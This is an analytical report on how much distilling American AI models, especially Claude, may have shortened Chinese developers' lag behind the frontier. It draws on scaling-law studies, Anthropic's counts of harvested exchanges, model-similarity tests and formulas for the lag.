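A second set of students trained on 300,000 mathematics examples shows that distillation on a narrow subject can harm a small model. The smallest student scored 23.6 points lower on general open-ended tasks when trained on traces than when trained on short answers. The loss shrank as students grew, to 1.6 points at 14 billion parameters. Larger students seem able to learn from specialised traces with little loss of general ability.

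### Distillation during pre-training

The experiments described so far all concern distillation after pre-training. The most systematic study of distillation during pre-training is *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned from the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token at each position. Each model was measured by its loss on new text, where lower is better. The loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave the actual next token.

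They found that a student's loss follows a formula of this form:

student's loss = teacher's loss + h × (A/N^a + B/T^b)^c

Here N is the student's number of parameters and T is the number of tokens it trains on. The researchers fitted A, B, a, b and c to their data. The last term represents the student's failure to imitate the teacher perfectly. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The factor h grows as the teacher becomes stronger relative to the student. The formula predicted the losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

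In this formula, a better teacher lowers the first term but raises h, because a weak student has more trouble imitating it. Beyond some point the increase in h is larger than the drop in the first term, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It depends on the difference in ability between student and teacher, which can have causes other than size. Interconnects reports a related problem in post-training, where answers from certain teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, so developers have to find by trial which teachers suit their model.

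Busbridge and colleagues also asked when distillation works better than ordinary pre-training. It never does if the developer has to train the teacher too and uses it for only one student. If a teacher already exists, as it does for a Chinese developer, distillation works better until the student's training compute reaches a threshold, beyond which ordinary training does as well or better. D therefore starts above 1 and falls to 1 as the student trains for longer. The threshold rises with the size of the student, so a large model can benefit for longer.

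The study doesn't establish that D is near 1 for Chinese flagship models. Their training uses far more compute than these experiments did, but the models are also far larger, and nobody has tested where the threshold lies at that size. More importantly, the study compares learning from a teacher with learning directly from web text, which is plentiful and free. The web has no comparable supply of long, correct solutions to hard problems or of successful programming sessions. Without a teacher, a developer has to pay experts to write them or have its own model find them through reinforcement learning. Chinese developers also can't use the study's distillation method on closed American models. The study is most useful as evidence that the capacity gap exists and that distillation saves less as the student improves.

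### Whether distilled data is only a starting point

Several people who train models think that results like DeepSeek's make distillation look more important than it is. Lambert argues that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires a model's own attempts, so distilled data can only help prepare a model for it. He accepts that distillation can produce "massive performance boosts" in areas where a developer has not yet built its own training process. But he doesn't consider it crucial to Chinese developers' post-training results, and he doubts that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months.

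Other sceptics go further and argue that developers could do without the distilled data. In their view, it mainly gives a model its first successes on a new kind of task, and reinforcement learning then produces most of the improvement. A developer without a teacher model could have its own model attempt each task many times, then train it on the successes. It could also hire experts to write solutions, as American companies do, and China has plenty of experts. The main difficulties are designing varied tasks, grading them reliably and preventing the model from cheating, and imitation solves none of these.

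R1-Zero is strong evidence for this position, because it is a large model that learned to reason from its own attempts, using a small fraction of the computing power needed for its pre-training. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's output, edited by people and other models, as the starting data for R1.

One of DeepSeek's smaller students, which received only distilled data, beat one that received 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the view that distilled data is no more than a starting point. The finding that distillation lets a student solve problems its original model could not solve is also hard to reconcile with that view.

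The disagreement is probably due to how strong each model was before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. It saw substantial gains only after moving to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A weak model rarely finds a good solution by itself, so it benefits greatly from training on another model's solutions, whereas a strong model finds enough of its own to learn from.

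Distillation can save a lot of compute even if it only gives a model a starting point. DeepSeek's method compares 16 attempts at the same question and makes the better ones more likely. If all 16 fail, none is better than the others, and the compute is wasted. A model that solves a type of task once in 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once in only 1.6% of these groups. If distillation raises its success rate to one in ten, 81% of the groups will contain a success, so the model learns from about 50 times as many questions. This saving is temporary, since a model that begins to succeed will soon need less help, but it comes when progress is slowest. Developers can also generate huge numbers of attempts and keep the rare successes, but this takes a lot of compute, which Chinese developers lack.

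Hiring experts would mostly require money rather than chips. If Chinese developers could replace American models' answers with human ones at a tolerable price, D would overstate how much losing access would slow them, because it is based on the assumption that they would make up the loss with compute.

The starting point should matter most for tasks where reinforcement learning is slow or attempts are hard to grade. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and R1 was only modestly better than V3 at fixing real software problems (49.2% against 42.0%). Examples of successful work by a stronger model would be especially valuable for such tasks. Lambert similarly says that Claude has become a more useful teacher for agent tasks than earlier versions were for other skills.

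A teacher can also stay involved during reinforcement learning. The student writes its own attempts and the teacher comments on or grades them, which avoids Lambert's objection that the attempts must be the student's own. In the most informative version, the teacher gives a probability for every token the student wrote, so the student learns where an attempt went wrong instead of just that it failed. Companies can do this when they train small models from their own large ones. According to Boizard and colleagues, Alibaba (in its Qwen3 report), DeepSeek and Mistral all reported that small models learn better and from fewer examples through distillation than through reinforcement learning alone. A developer using a closed American model as the teacher can get grades and written corrections but no probabilities, so it would probably gain less.

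### From small students to near-frontier models

The main weakness of this evidence is that almost every experiment uses small students, while the estimate for China concerns models close to the frontier. The largest student had 70 billion parameters in DeepSeek's experiment, 24 billion in Mistral's, 14 billion in that of Boizard and colleagues, and 12.6 billion in that of Busbridge and colleagues. DeepSeek's V3, released in 2024, already had 671 billion.

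D is probably smaller for a near-frontier developer. Its model is already close to the teacher, so it has less to learn. Reinforcement learning also works much better on its model than on a small one, as R1-Zero demonstrated. The developer usually can't see the teacher's reasoning traces, which accounted for much of the benefit in the experiments. The published tests also favour subjects like mathematics, where answers are easy to check and a developer least needs a teacher.

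Other considerations suggest a larger D. A large student can learn more from the teacher without losing its other skills. Near-frontier developers also collect far more than 4 billion tokens, if the American companies' accusations are accurate, and concentrate on agent tasks that take a lot of computing power to learn by trial and error. The experiments also omit the use of American models to clean data and grade attempts.

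They also leave out research costs. DeepSeek tried two other ways of teaching a model to reason, grading each intermediate step and using the search method of the Go program AlphaGo, and gave up on both. Its published training cost for R1 does not include those failed attempts. A developer that distils the finished model does not have to repeat them, and since developers use most of their compute on experiments, this could be a large part of what distillation saves.

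For broad capability, the experiments are compatible with a D between about 2 and 6. The upper end comes from Olmo 3, and the middle from the science and programming scores of DeepSeek's student models. No experiment establishes the lower end, which allows for hidden traces and for student models that are already strong. Much higher figures, such as those for MATH, apply to narrow skills and should not be used to estimate how far China trails overall.

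## Evidence of how much distillation has taken place

A developer can save compute through distillation only if it has collected enough data. Most of the public evidence on how much Chinese developers have collected comes from the American companies whose models they used. Anthropic has given the most detail, with counts for individual firms.

### What Anthropic has counted

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) discloses 16 million exchanges, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. An exchange is presumably one request and Claude's reply. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's collection while it was still going on. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

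Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers. Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies this time and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below assume that "between May and July" means all 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
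| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million messages. Hindustan Times describes it as more than 180 million in five months, but Anthropic did not count any single company's messages for that long. DeepSeek's figure covers two weeks. At the same daily rate, DeepSeek would have reached almost 80 million between May and July, but there is no evidence that it kept up that rate.

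Adding up figures from different disclosures would count some exchanges twice. In a 10 June letter to two senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Most of that period is also covered by the 151 million figure. Either Alibaba's traffic rose from about 640,000 exchanges a day to more than two million after 5 June, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed in the earlier period.

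OpenAI has made similar accusations with less detail. In January 2025 it said that DeepSeek might have trained on its data without permission. In February 2026 it told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. In September, American security agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, named six Chinese firms that they said had been collecting outputs from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Even a perfect count of Claude traffic would therefore leave out an unknown amount of distillation from other American models.

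### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic says it attributed the February traffic with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Exame reports that the accounts in Alibaba's case were treated as one coordinated effort because they all used the same fixed instruction.

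This seems to be good evidence that the companies were involved, but weaker evidence for the exact counts, because outsiders don't have the logs or the rules Anthropic used to assign each exchange to a company. Chinese developers mostly reach Claude through resellers, and one reseller can serve many customers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it had to decide which company each exchange came from.

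The account numbers are also hard to reconcile. The June letter mentions almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for Alibaba. The September report describes two main pools, one of nearly 5,000 accounts and another of unstated size, and says that more than 3,500 accounts were active at the peak. These figures may all be correct, but nobody outside the company can confirm them.

Many of the exchanges were not simply training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period, presented Claude's replies as coming from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the replies. The main purpose of these requests may have been to serve customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Other requests had Claude grade answers or write new tasks for reinforcement learning. Cleaning and grading don't produce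 text for a student model to imitate, so a large number of exchanges may correspond to a much smaller dataset.

Anthropic's totals may also be too low, because it can count only the distillation it detects. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude and that MiniMax set up a reselling business to gather such transcripts, but it gives no volume for either. When a developer buys transcripts, the original traffic looks like that of ordinary users.

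### From exchanges to tokens

To compare these counts with the experiments, an analyst has to convert exchanges into tokens, and Anthropic's disclosures don't say how long the exchanges were. Epoch AI guessed that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens, by multiplying a rounded 10 million exchanges by 10,000 tokens each. Spread over the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic reported, 100 billion tokens comes to about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain

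151 million × 7,700 ≈ 1.2 trillion tokens.

Alibaba's estimated total is roughly 270 times the 4.3 billion tokens in DeepSeek's R1 dataset, but the length of each exchange is very uncertain. Lambert of Interconnects suggests 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would put Alibaba's total between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens.

However, much of this text may be repetition. When a model works as an agent, the software usually sends it the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose a programming session takes 50 steps and each one adds 1,000 tokens. The first exchange contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 50,000, for a total of 1.275 million. The session has only 50,000 tokens of distinct text, so adding up the exchanges overstates the amount of distinct text about 25-fold. Programming and agent tasks were among the main targets of the alleged campaigns, so the overcount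 could be large if the assumed 10,000 tokens include the repeated text.

Developers also throw away much of what they collect. Lambert says most distillation uses many tokens to process and refine existing data and yields only a few high-quality training tokens. Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at ByteDance, gave a rough ratio for a related task in a talk on 3 December. He said that making 100 trillion tokens of synthetic pre-training data might require generating 1,000 trillion, according to *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Distilled answers from a strong model may need less filtering than that.

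If one token in ten is usable, the counts look like this:

| Company | Tokens at 7,700 per exchange | Usable tokens | Compared with DeepSeek's R1 dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1,160 billion | 116 billion | 27 times |
| Moonshot AI | 177 billion | 18 billion | 4 times |
| MiniMax (February count) | 100 billion | 10 billion | 2.3 times |
| DeepSeek (two weeks in July) | 93 billion | 9 billion | 2.2 times |
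| Zhipu AI | 26 billion | 2.6 billion | 0.6 times |
| Xiaomi | 3 billion | 0.3 billion | 0.07 times |

Alibaba would have had plenty of data even if it kept only one token in a hundred. A lack of data could well have limited what Zhipu and Xiaomi learned from Claude, at least from the exchanges that Anthropic counted.

The R1 dataset is a low standard of comparison, though, because DeepSeek was training small models, mostly on mathematics and programming. Lambert's team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens, and he thinks ten times as much would be very reasonable. Only Alibaba comes close to that amount. Zhu said that a few trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training would quickly make a model much more capable. No company in the table had collected that much from Claude, so if he meant the figure literally, a developer would also need other sources, such as other American models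 or open Chinese ones.

Alibaba made about 80% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in September, but most of the Chinese models that analysts used to measure the gap in 2026 came from Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges are therefore probably more relevant to explaining the gap than Alibaba's 151 million.

### Whether the timing fits

Most of the exchanges in the September report also came too late to explain the gap that analysts measured in the spring. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, but the large counts for DeepSeek and Moonshot start in May or later. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in the February disclosure could have contributed to K2.6. DeepSeek's 150,000 would come to about 1.2 billion tokens before filtering, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on V4.

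DeepSeek might have taken more from Claude than Anthropic detected, or relied on other American models. If it did neither, distillation did less for V4 than the July figures would suggest. By July DeepSeek had made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, so Lambert's judgement about the company no longer describes its practice. But those exchanges could have helped only models later than V4.

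The gap averaged about seven months from 2023 to 2025, and it was not much shorter in 2026, when Anthropic was detecting far more collection. This is weak evidence that distillation matters less than the volume of collection suggests, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting collection, and a growing shortage of chips could have offset a growing benefit from distillation.

### Chinese papers and documents

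Chinese publications provide evidence that does not depend on the American companies. For the article published in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the results, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In another paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate several AI agents.

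In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation in manufacturing but doesn't tell companies to distil American models. Chinese developers have recently asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection, according to one person familiar with the discussions.

The Jamestown Foundation reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and came to a similar view. Some of the papers were by military researchers, including a group that distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models for summarising computer code. Jamestown calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese AI, but also says its role is "not decisive". Both could be true if Chinese developers could make progress without distillation but would be further behind.

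Neither review shows how much data went into a leading Chinese model. Most of the projects they describe involve small models and thousands of examples, and companies have little reason to publish what they did for a flagship model. Jamestown notes that journals often take one to two years to publish, so many of the papers describe work with the American models of 2023 and 2024. The reviews do establish that the practice is common and that Chinese engineers are skilled at it.

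### Resemblance between models

Researchers have also looked for distillation by testing whether Chinese models behave like American ones. Jamestown describes a study led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences that used prompts designed to make models reveal where they came from. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator.

These answers do not prove that a developer queried OpenAI's models. The web now contains a great deal of text written by AI models, including the OpenAI answers in V3's pre-training data, and a model could learn to call itself ChatGPT from that text.

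Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, looked for subtler habits. They gave 18 models 150 simulated customer-service tasks, such as cancelling a flight, and compared how each model used its tools with how Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. One score covers only optional choices, such as looking up a booking before cancelling it, because every successful model has to call the cancellation tool. They averaged this score with one for habits such as checking the result after making a change, and another for how a model reuses one tool's output in later steps. Separately, they had another AI model rate the similarity of the wording from 1 to 5.

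| Model | Similarity in tool use | Similarity in wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi K2 (with reasoning) | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.3% | 3.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 3.05 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.5% | 2.60 |
| Kimi K2 (without reasoning) | 77.9% | 3.46 |
| Doubao 1.6 (medium reasoning) | 77.5% | 2.88 |
| GPT-5 | 76.1% | 2.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.9% | 2.40 |

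By Yang and colleagues' measure of similarity, Kimi K2 resembles Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost as closely as another Claude model does. They tested the measure by distilling a model themselves. The student's tool use became more like its teacher's and less like an unrelated model's, so the measure seems to detect more than general improvement.

The differences are small, however. GPT-4.1 came out months before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and can't have learned from it, yet scores only three points below Kimi K2. Turning off Kimi's reasoning changes its score by nearly five points. The similarity in wording is stronger evidence, since Kimi is well ahead of every American model from another company. Together the two measures make it likely that Kimi K2 learned from Claude, directly or through text Claude wrote, but they can't show whether it learned from a million tokens or a hundred billion.

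*TokenPrint* (2026), which compares the words to which models give the highest probability after each of 250 prompts, warns that two models can also look alike because they divide text into tokens in the same way or because some tokens are common everywhere. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of favourite words and phrases that seems to show DeepSeek switching from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. But Epoch has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and is unsure what to make of either claim.

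Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the American government found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to its model's text, and a student model trained on that text can pick it up. Watermarks would be harder to explain by shared habits, though students might also pick them up from text that users had posted online.

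### Replies from China, and the accusers' interests

Chinese companies have mostly stayed silent. None of the three firms accused in February had replied when Latent Space, an AI newsletter, covered the story, and Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times in June. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, told the newspaper that distillation is common across the industry and called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Less than three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime. Beijing has accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures.

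These replies defend the practice or question the accusers' motives, but they don't offer different numbers. Anthropic does compete with cheap Chinese models, and it has long supported export controls. In its February post, it argued that distillation explains a significant part of China's progress, and that this progress should therefore not count as evidence that the controls have failed. In its June letter, it asked Congress to close the loopholes through which Chinese developers get American chips. A large count supports both arguments. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic for allegedly copying song lyrics to train Claude, which it defends as fair use. The lawsuits may make its complaint about distillation look less principled, but they don't affect whether its counts are right.

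Anthropic also stands to lose revenue by acting on its accusations, because distillers pay for at least some of their access. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's new defences may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. If that is even roughly right, Anthropic must be blocking a very large amount of traffic, although some of it presumably comes from ordinary customers in China.

ByteDance says it does not distil. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July to give up some short-term gains rather than use other companies' outputs to climb the rankings, according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*. The company reportedly enforces a ban by monitoring employees' use of model APIs, and some of them think the refusal to distil is one reason its models trail those of other Chinese developers, according to *AI競爭白熱化！張一鳴喊「拒絕蒸餾」* from the Taiwanese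 outlet 聯合新聞網. Zhu gave a technical reason for the policy, saying that distilled data improves a model so quickly that researchers can no longer tell whether their own pre-training was any good.

Among Chinese developers, ByteDance comes closest to working without distillation, and it has more chips than most of its rivals. If it really trails them because of its ban on distillation, distillation must help them a good deal. But ByteDance may differ from them in other ways, and a company that has fallen behind has an obvious reason to blame a principled choice. Outsiders also don't know how strictly it avoided distillation before this summer.

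## Combining the measurements into an estimate

The formula for the expected lag leaves distillation out, but it needs only one change to include it. If distillation multiplies the value of a developer's compute by D, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and a D of 4 does as well as one that has a quarter of the leader's compute and doesn't distil. The ratio that matters is therefore R divided by D, and the expected gap becomes

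L = 12 × ln(R/D) / ln(g)

With R = 16, D = 4 and g = 12.9, L is 12 × 1.386 / 2.557, or 6.5 months. This reproduces IFP's estimate, in which compute alone would put Chinese developers 13 months behind and distillation halves that gap.

The months recovered equal the gap without distillation minus the gap with it, or 12 × ln(D) / ln(g). This does not depend on R, so an analyst can estimate it without trusting the chip counts. Dividing the months recovered by the gap without distillation gives the share of the gap closed, ln(D) / ln(R), which does not depend on g and so can be estimated even if the growth rates are unreliable.

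This table uses a compute ratio of 16 and 3.25 months per doubling.

| D | Share of gap closed | Months recovered | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15% | 1.9 | 11.1 months |
| 2 | 25% | 3.25 | 9.75 months |
| 3 | 40% | 5.2 | 7.8 months |
| 4 | 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 months |
| 6 | 65% | 8.4 | 4.6 months |
| 10 | 83% | 10.8 | 2.2 months |

If g were 30 instead of 12.9, a D of 4 would still close half the gap. But the gap without distillation would be only 9.8 months, so distillation would recover 4.9 months instead of 6.5.

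The formula becomes unrealistic when D is large. A D of 10 implies a gap of 2.2 months, which leaves very little time for a developer to wait for an American model's release, collect its answers and train on them. A D above 16 would imply that Chinese developers are ahead, although distillation can't take a student beyond the best available teacher. D should shrink as a student gets closer to its teacher, so a D of 4 only applies to developers about as far behind as the Chinese ones are now.

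### Where the factor of four comes from

No published experiment measures D for a model near the frontier, so IFP had to infer it. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calibrated its estimate on evidence such as DeepSeek's R1 experiments. ChinaTalk calls this evidence useful but scarce.

Those experiments are compatible with a factor of four, but also with values from about 3 to orders of magnitude, depending on the test and the baseline. Even a single result can produce very different values of D. For example, Hindustan Times mentions a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 distilled examples. That improvement is equivalent to using 36 times the compute if tenfold compute adds 20 points on the test, but only six times if it adds 40.

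The undistilled models in these experiments may also have learned from American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that Alibaba used large-scale distillation to improve its Qwen models. DeepSeek's comparison student, trained by reinforcement learning alone, was a Qwen2.5 model. If Alibaba was already distilling when it made Qwen2.5, that student had already benefited from distillation, and the experiment understates D.

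The advisory also says that DeepSeek collected reasoning from American models to train R1 and V3. This claim goes further than DeepSeek's own account of how OpenAI's answers got into V3's pre-training data. R1-Zero started from V3, so if the agencies are right, it is weaker evidence that a model can learn to reason without a teacher.

A D of 4 looks somewhat high, judging by how much work distillation would have to replace. It would mean that distillation saves three-quarters of the compute a developer would otherwise need. American firms use a little more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, so if distillation replaced all of that work and nothing else, D would be only slightly above 2. To reach 4, distillation would also have to save a lot of pre-training or spare developers many failed experiments. It might spare them the experiments, but it can't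 replace all reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear whether the factor measures the effect of covert distillation or of all distillation. ChinaTalk says that IFP estimated the effect of covert distillation, but DeepSeek's experiments compare models trained with a teacher to models trained without one. A Chinese developer that lost only its unauthorised access could still distil open models, including Chinese ones, and use whatever American outputs it could get legally. If IFP's factor comes mainly from experiments like DeepSeek's, it is closer to an estimate of all distillation, and covert distillation has a smaller effect.

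ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both give IFP's result as a single figure, but the inputs suggest a wide range. The experiments support a D between about 2 and 6, and the better-supported growth rates put g between about 10 and 30. Combining the extremes gives 2.5 to 9 months recovered. Most of that uncertainty comes from D. Varying D with g fixed at 12.9 gives 3.25 to 8.4 months, while varying g with D fixed at 4 gives only about 5 to 7.

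### The residual method

IFP's bottom-up method starts from how much compute distillation saves, while the residual method starts from the observed gap. An analyst calculates how far behind Chinese developers should be based on compute alone, subtracts how far behind they actually are, and attributes the difference to distillation. This requires no experiments on distillation, but any error in the compute ratio or the observed gap directly affects the estimate.

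This table shows how many months of each observed gap are left to explain at 3.25 months per doubling. The observed gaps are the low end of the range for late 2026, 80,000 Hours' figure, and the high end of the range.

| Compute ratio | Expected gap | Left to explain if the observed gap is 5 months | If it is 6.5 months | If it is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 months | 2.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
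| 10 | 10.8 months | 5.8 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 13.0 months | 8.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 14.0 months | 9.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The choice between comparing countries and comparing companies can account for most of the estimated effect of distillation. The AI Futures Project's ratio of 5 compares all the chips in the two countries, and an analyst who used it would conclude that distillation hardly matters. The leading developers are much further apart than that. IFP's national ratio of 10 leaves about four months unexplained.

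The growth rate also matters more here than in the bottom-up method. With a ratio of 16 and an observed gap of 6.5 months, raising g from 12.9 to 30 reduces the unexplained part from 6.5 months to 3.3 and the implied D from 4 to about 2.5. In the bottom-up method, the same change leaves D at 4 and reduces the months recovered only to 4.9.

The method's results are even more erratic across different dates. Since 2023 the gap has varied between four and 14 months, according to Epoch AI. If the expected gap had been 13 months throughout, distillation would have been worth nine months at the narrowest point, equivalent to almost seven times the compute. At the widest point, it would have set Chinese developers back by a month. The compute ratio has presumably changed over these years, but probably not enough to explain such a large swing. Most of the swing probably reflects the timing of releases.

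The gap also narrowed early. In charts published by SCSP, it fell from roughly 26 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about nine by November 2025. The largest campaigns that Anthropic has counted took place in 2026, so they can't have caused the narrowing. Earlier distillation might have, since the American agencies say Chinese companies have been collecting outputs since at least late 2024. SCSP says it isn't possible to separate Chinese developers' own progress from what they gained through distillation using benchmark data.

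The two methods use partly different evidence, so we can check each against the other. IFP's bottom-up estimate predicts a gap of 6.5 months, and 80,000 Hours reports the same figure for the observed gap. If IFP chose its D from the experiments alone, this match is some evidence that its inputs are right. But the experiments allow many values of D, and if IFP chose one that fitted the observed gap, the match is very little evidence. ChinaTalk's description of the calibration is compatible with either possibility.

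Even a genuine match would confirm only the combination of R, D and g, not their individual values. An R of 8 with a D of 2 also predicts 6.5 months, as does an R of 32 with a D of 8.

### What else the residual includes

Anything that helps Chinese developers and is missing from the compute calculation ends up in the residual. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part consists of domestic compute, talent and data. The American part includes distillation, smuggled compute, training environments bought from suppliers, espionage, returning researchers, and help from American models. Such help differs from distillation because it doesn't require training on a model's answers, as when a Chinese engineer uses Claude to write training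 software.

The expected gap of 13 months already assumes perfect copying of methods, so copied methods should not be counted as part of the residual. If methods arrive late, the residual is longer.

Copying methods can still affect the residual by saving research compute. Suppose this lowers the relevant compute ratio from 16, the ratio for all the compute developers use, to 10, roughly the ratio for final training runs. The expected gap would then fall from 13 months to 10.8, and copied methods would account for 2.2 of the 6.5 months that seemed to come from distillation.

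Cheaper data has a similar effect. Suppose, as ChinaTalk does, that a company waits a few months and then buys its datasets and training environments for a tenth of the price. If data had taken 20% of its budget and compute the other 80%, the company could increase its compute by about 22%, which is worth almost one month. The 20% is invented, and a Chinese company may have trouble turning the savings into chips, which would reduce the benefit unless it found another good use for the money.

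Chinese developers also have many excellent researchers. Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. This count includes people who work for American companies, so it doesn't show that China has an advantage. 80,000 Hours reports that a growing number of those who study in China stay there. Good researchers would reduce the gap by choosing better experiments or wasting less compute. An analyst using the residual method would credit all of that reduction to distillation.

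Chips that analysts miss can have a larger effect. If a developer has twice the compute that an analyst counted, the true expected gap is 3.25 months shorter, and the residual shrinks by the same amount. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports a White House statement that Moonshot AI used American chips in Thailand and trained Kimi K3 on data illicitly obtained from American developers. The residual cannot show how much the chips and the data each contributed.

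The estimate also depends on how chips are distributed among Chinese companies, because the observed gap depends on the best Chinese model. If its developer has twice as many chips as the average leading Chinese developer, the relevant ratio is 8 instead of 16 and the expected gap is 9.75 months. But most of the strongest Chinese models of 2026 came from startups, which have fewer chips than Alibaba or ByteDance. If the ratio for such a startup is 32, the expected gap is 16.25 months, and the residual implies a D of 8.

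### When test scores overstate the gain

The residual is also too large if Chinese models do better on tests than in ordinary use. The size of this error depends greatly on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on those CAISI chose. Subtracting these lags from 13 months leaves 11 and five months, which imply a D of about 10 with DeepSeek's tests and 3 with CAISI's.

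For Kimi K3 the disagreement is even larger. Moonshot claims that it is comparable to the best American models, while a joint American and British government assessment concludes that it is closer to six months behind in cybersecurity, as Chris McGuire points out in the CFR discussion. Parity would leave the entire 13 months to explain, and a six-month gap leaves seven. (The government figure covers only one field, so it is not a measure of the overall gap.)

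Distillation itself may contribute to this error. A student can learn to do well on the kinds of tasks it was trained on without gaining as much general ability, as happened with DeepSeek's smallest student. If this also happens with flagship models, distillation reduced the measured gap, but Chinese developers would be further behind on unfamiliar work than their scores suggest.

This problem also affects the bottom-up method, since the experiments measure D with similar tests. Both methods could therefore give an estimate of 6.5 months recovered through distillation, and that estimate could still be too high for general capability. Private tests and new tasks would help detect this error, especially in subjects that developers had little reason to distil.

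### Dividing the residual among several causes

If the causes act as independent multipliers on compute, the months they contribute can be added together. These invented figures show how a residual of 6.5 months, or a factor of four, could have several causes.

| Cause | Equivalent multiple of compute | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 2 | 3.25 |
| Chips that the analyst missed | 1.33 | 1.35 |
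| Scores that overstate ability | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Cheaper data | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| Together | 4 | 6.5 |

Distillation is the largest cause here, but it accounts for only half of the residual. An analyst who attributed the whole residual to distillation would estimate D as 4, when it is 2.

The causes may depend on one another. A developer needs chips to train on the data it collects, and skilled engineers to choose and filter that data. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close only because of their talent, their use of loopholes in the export controls, and their distillation of American models. If each is necessary, losing any one could set these developers back by more than its share in such a table.

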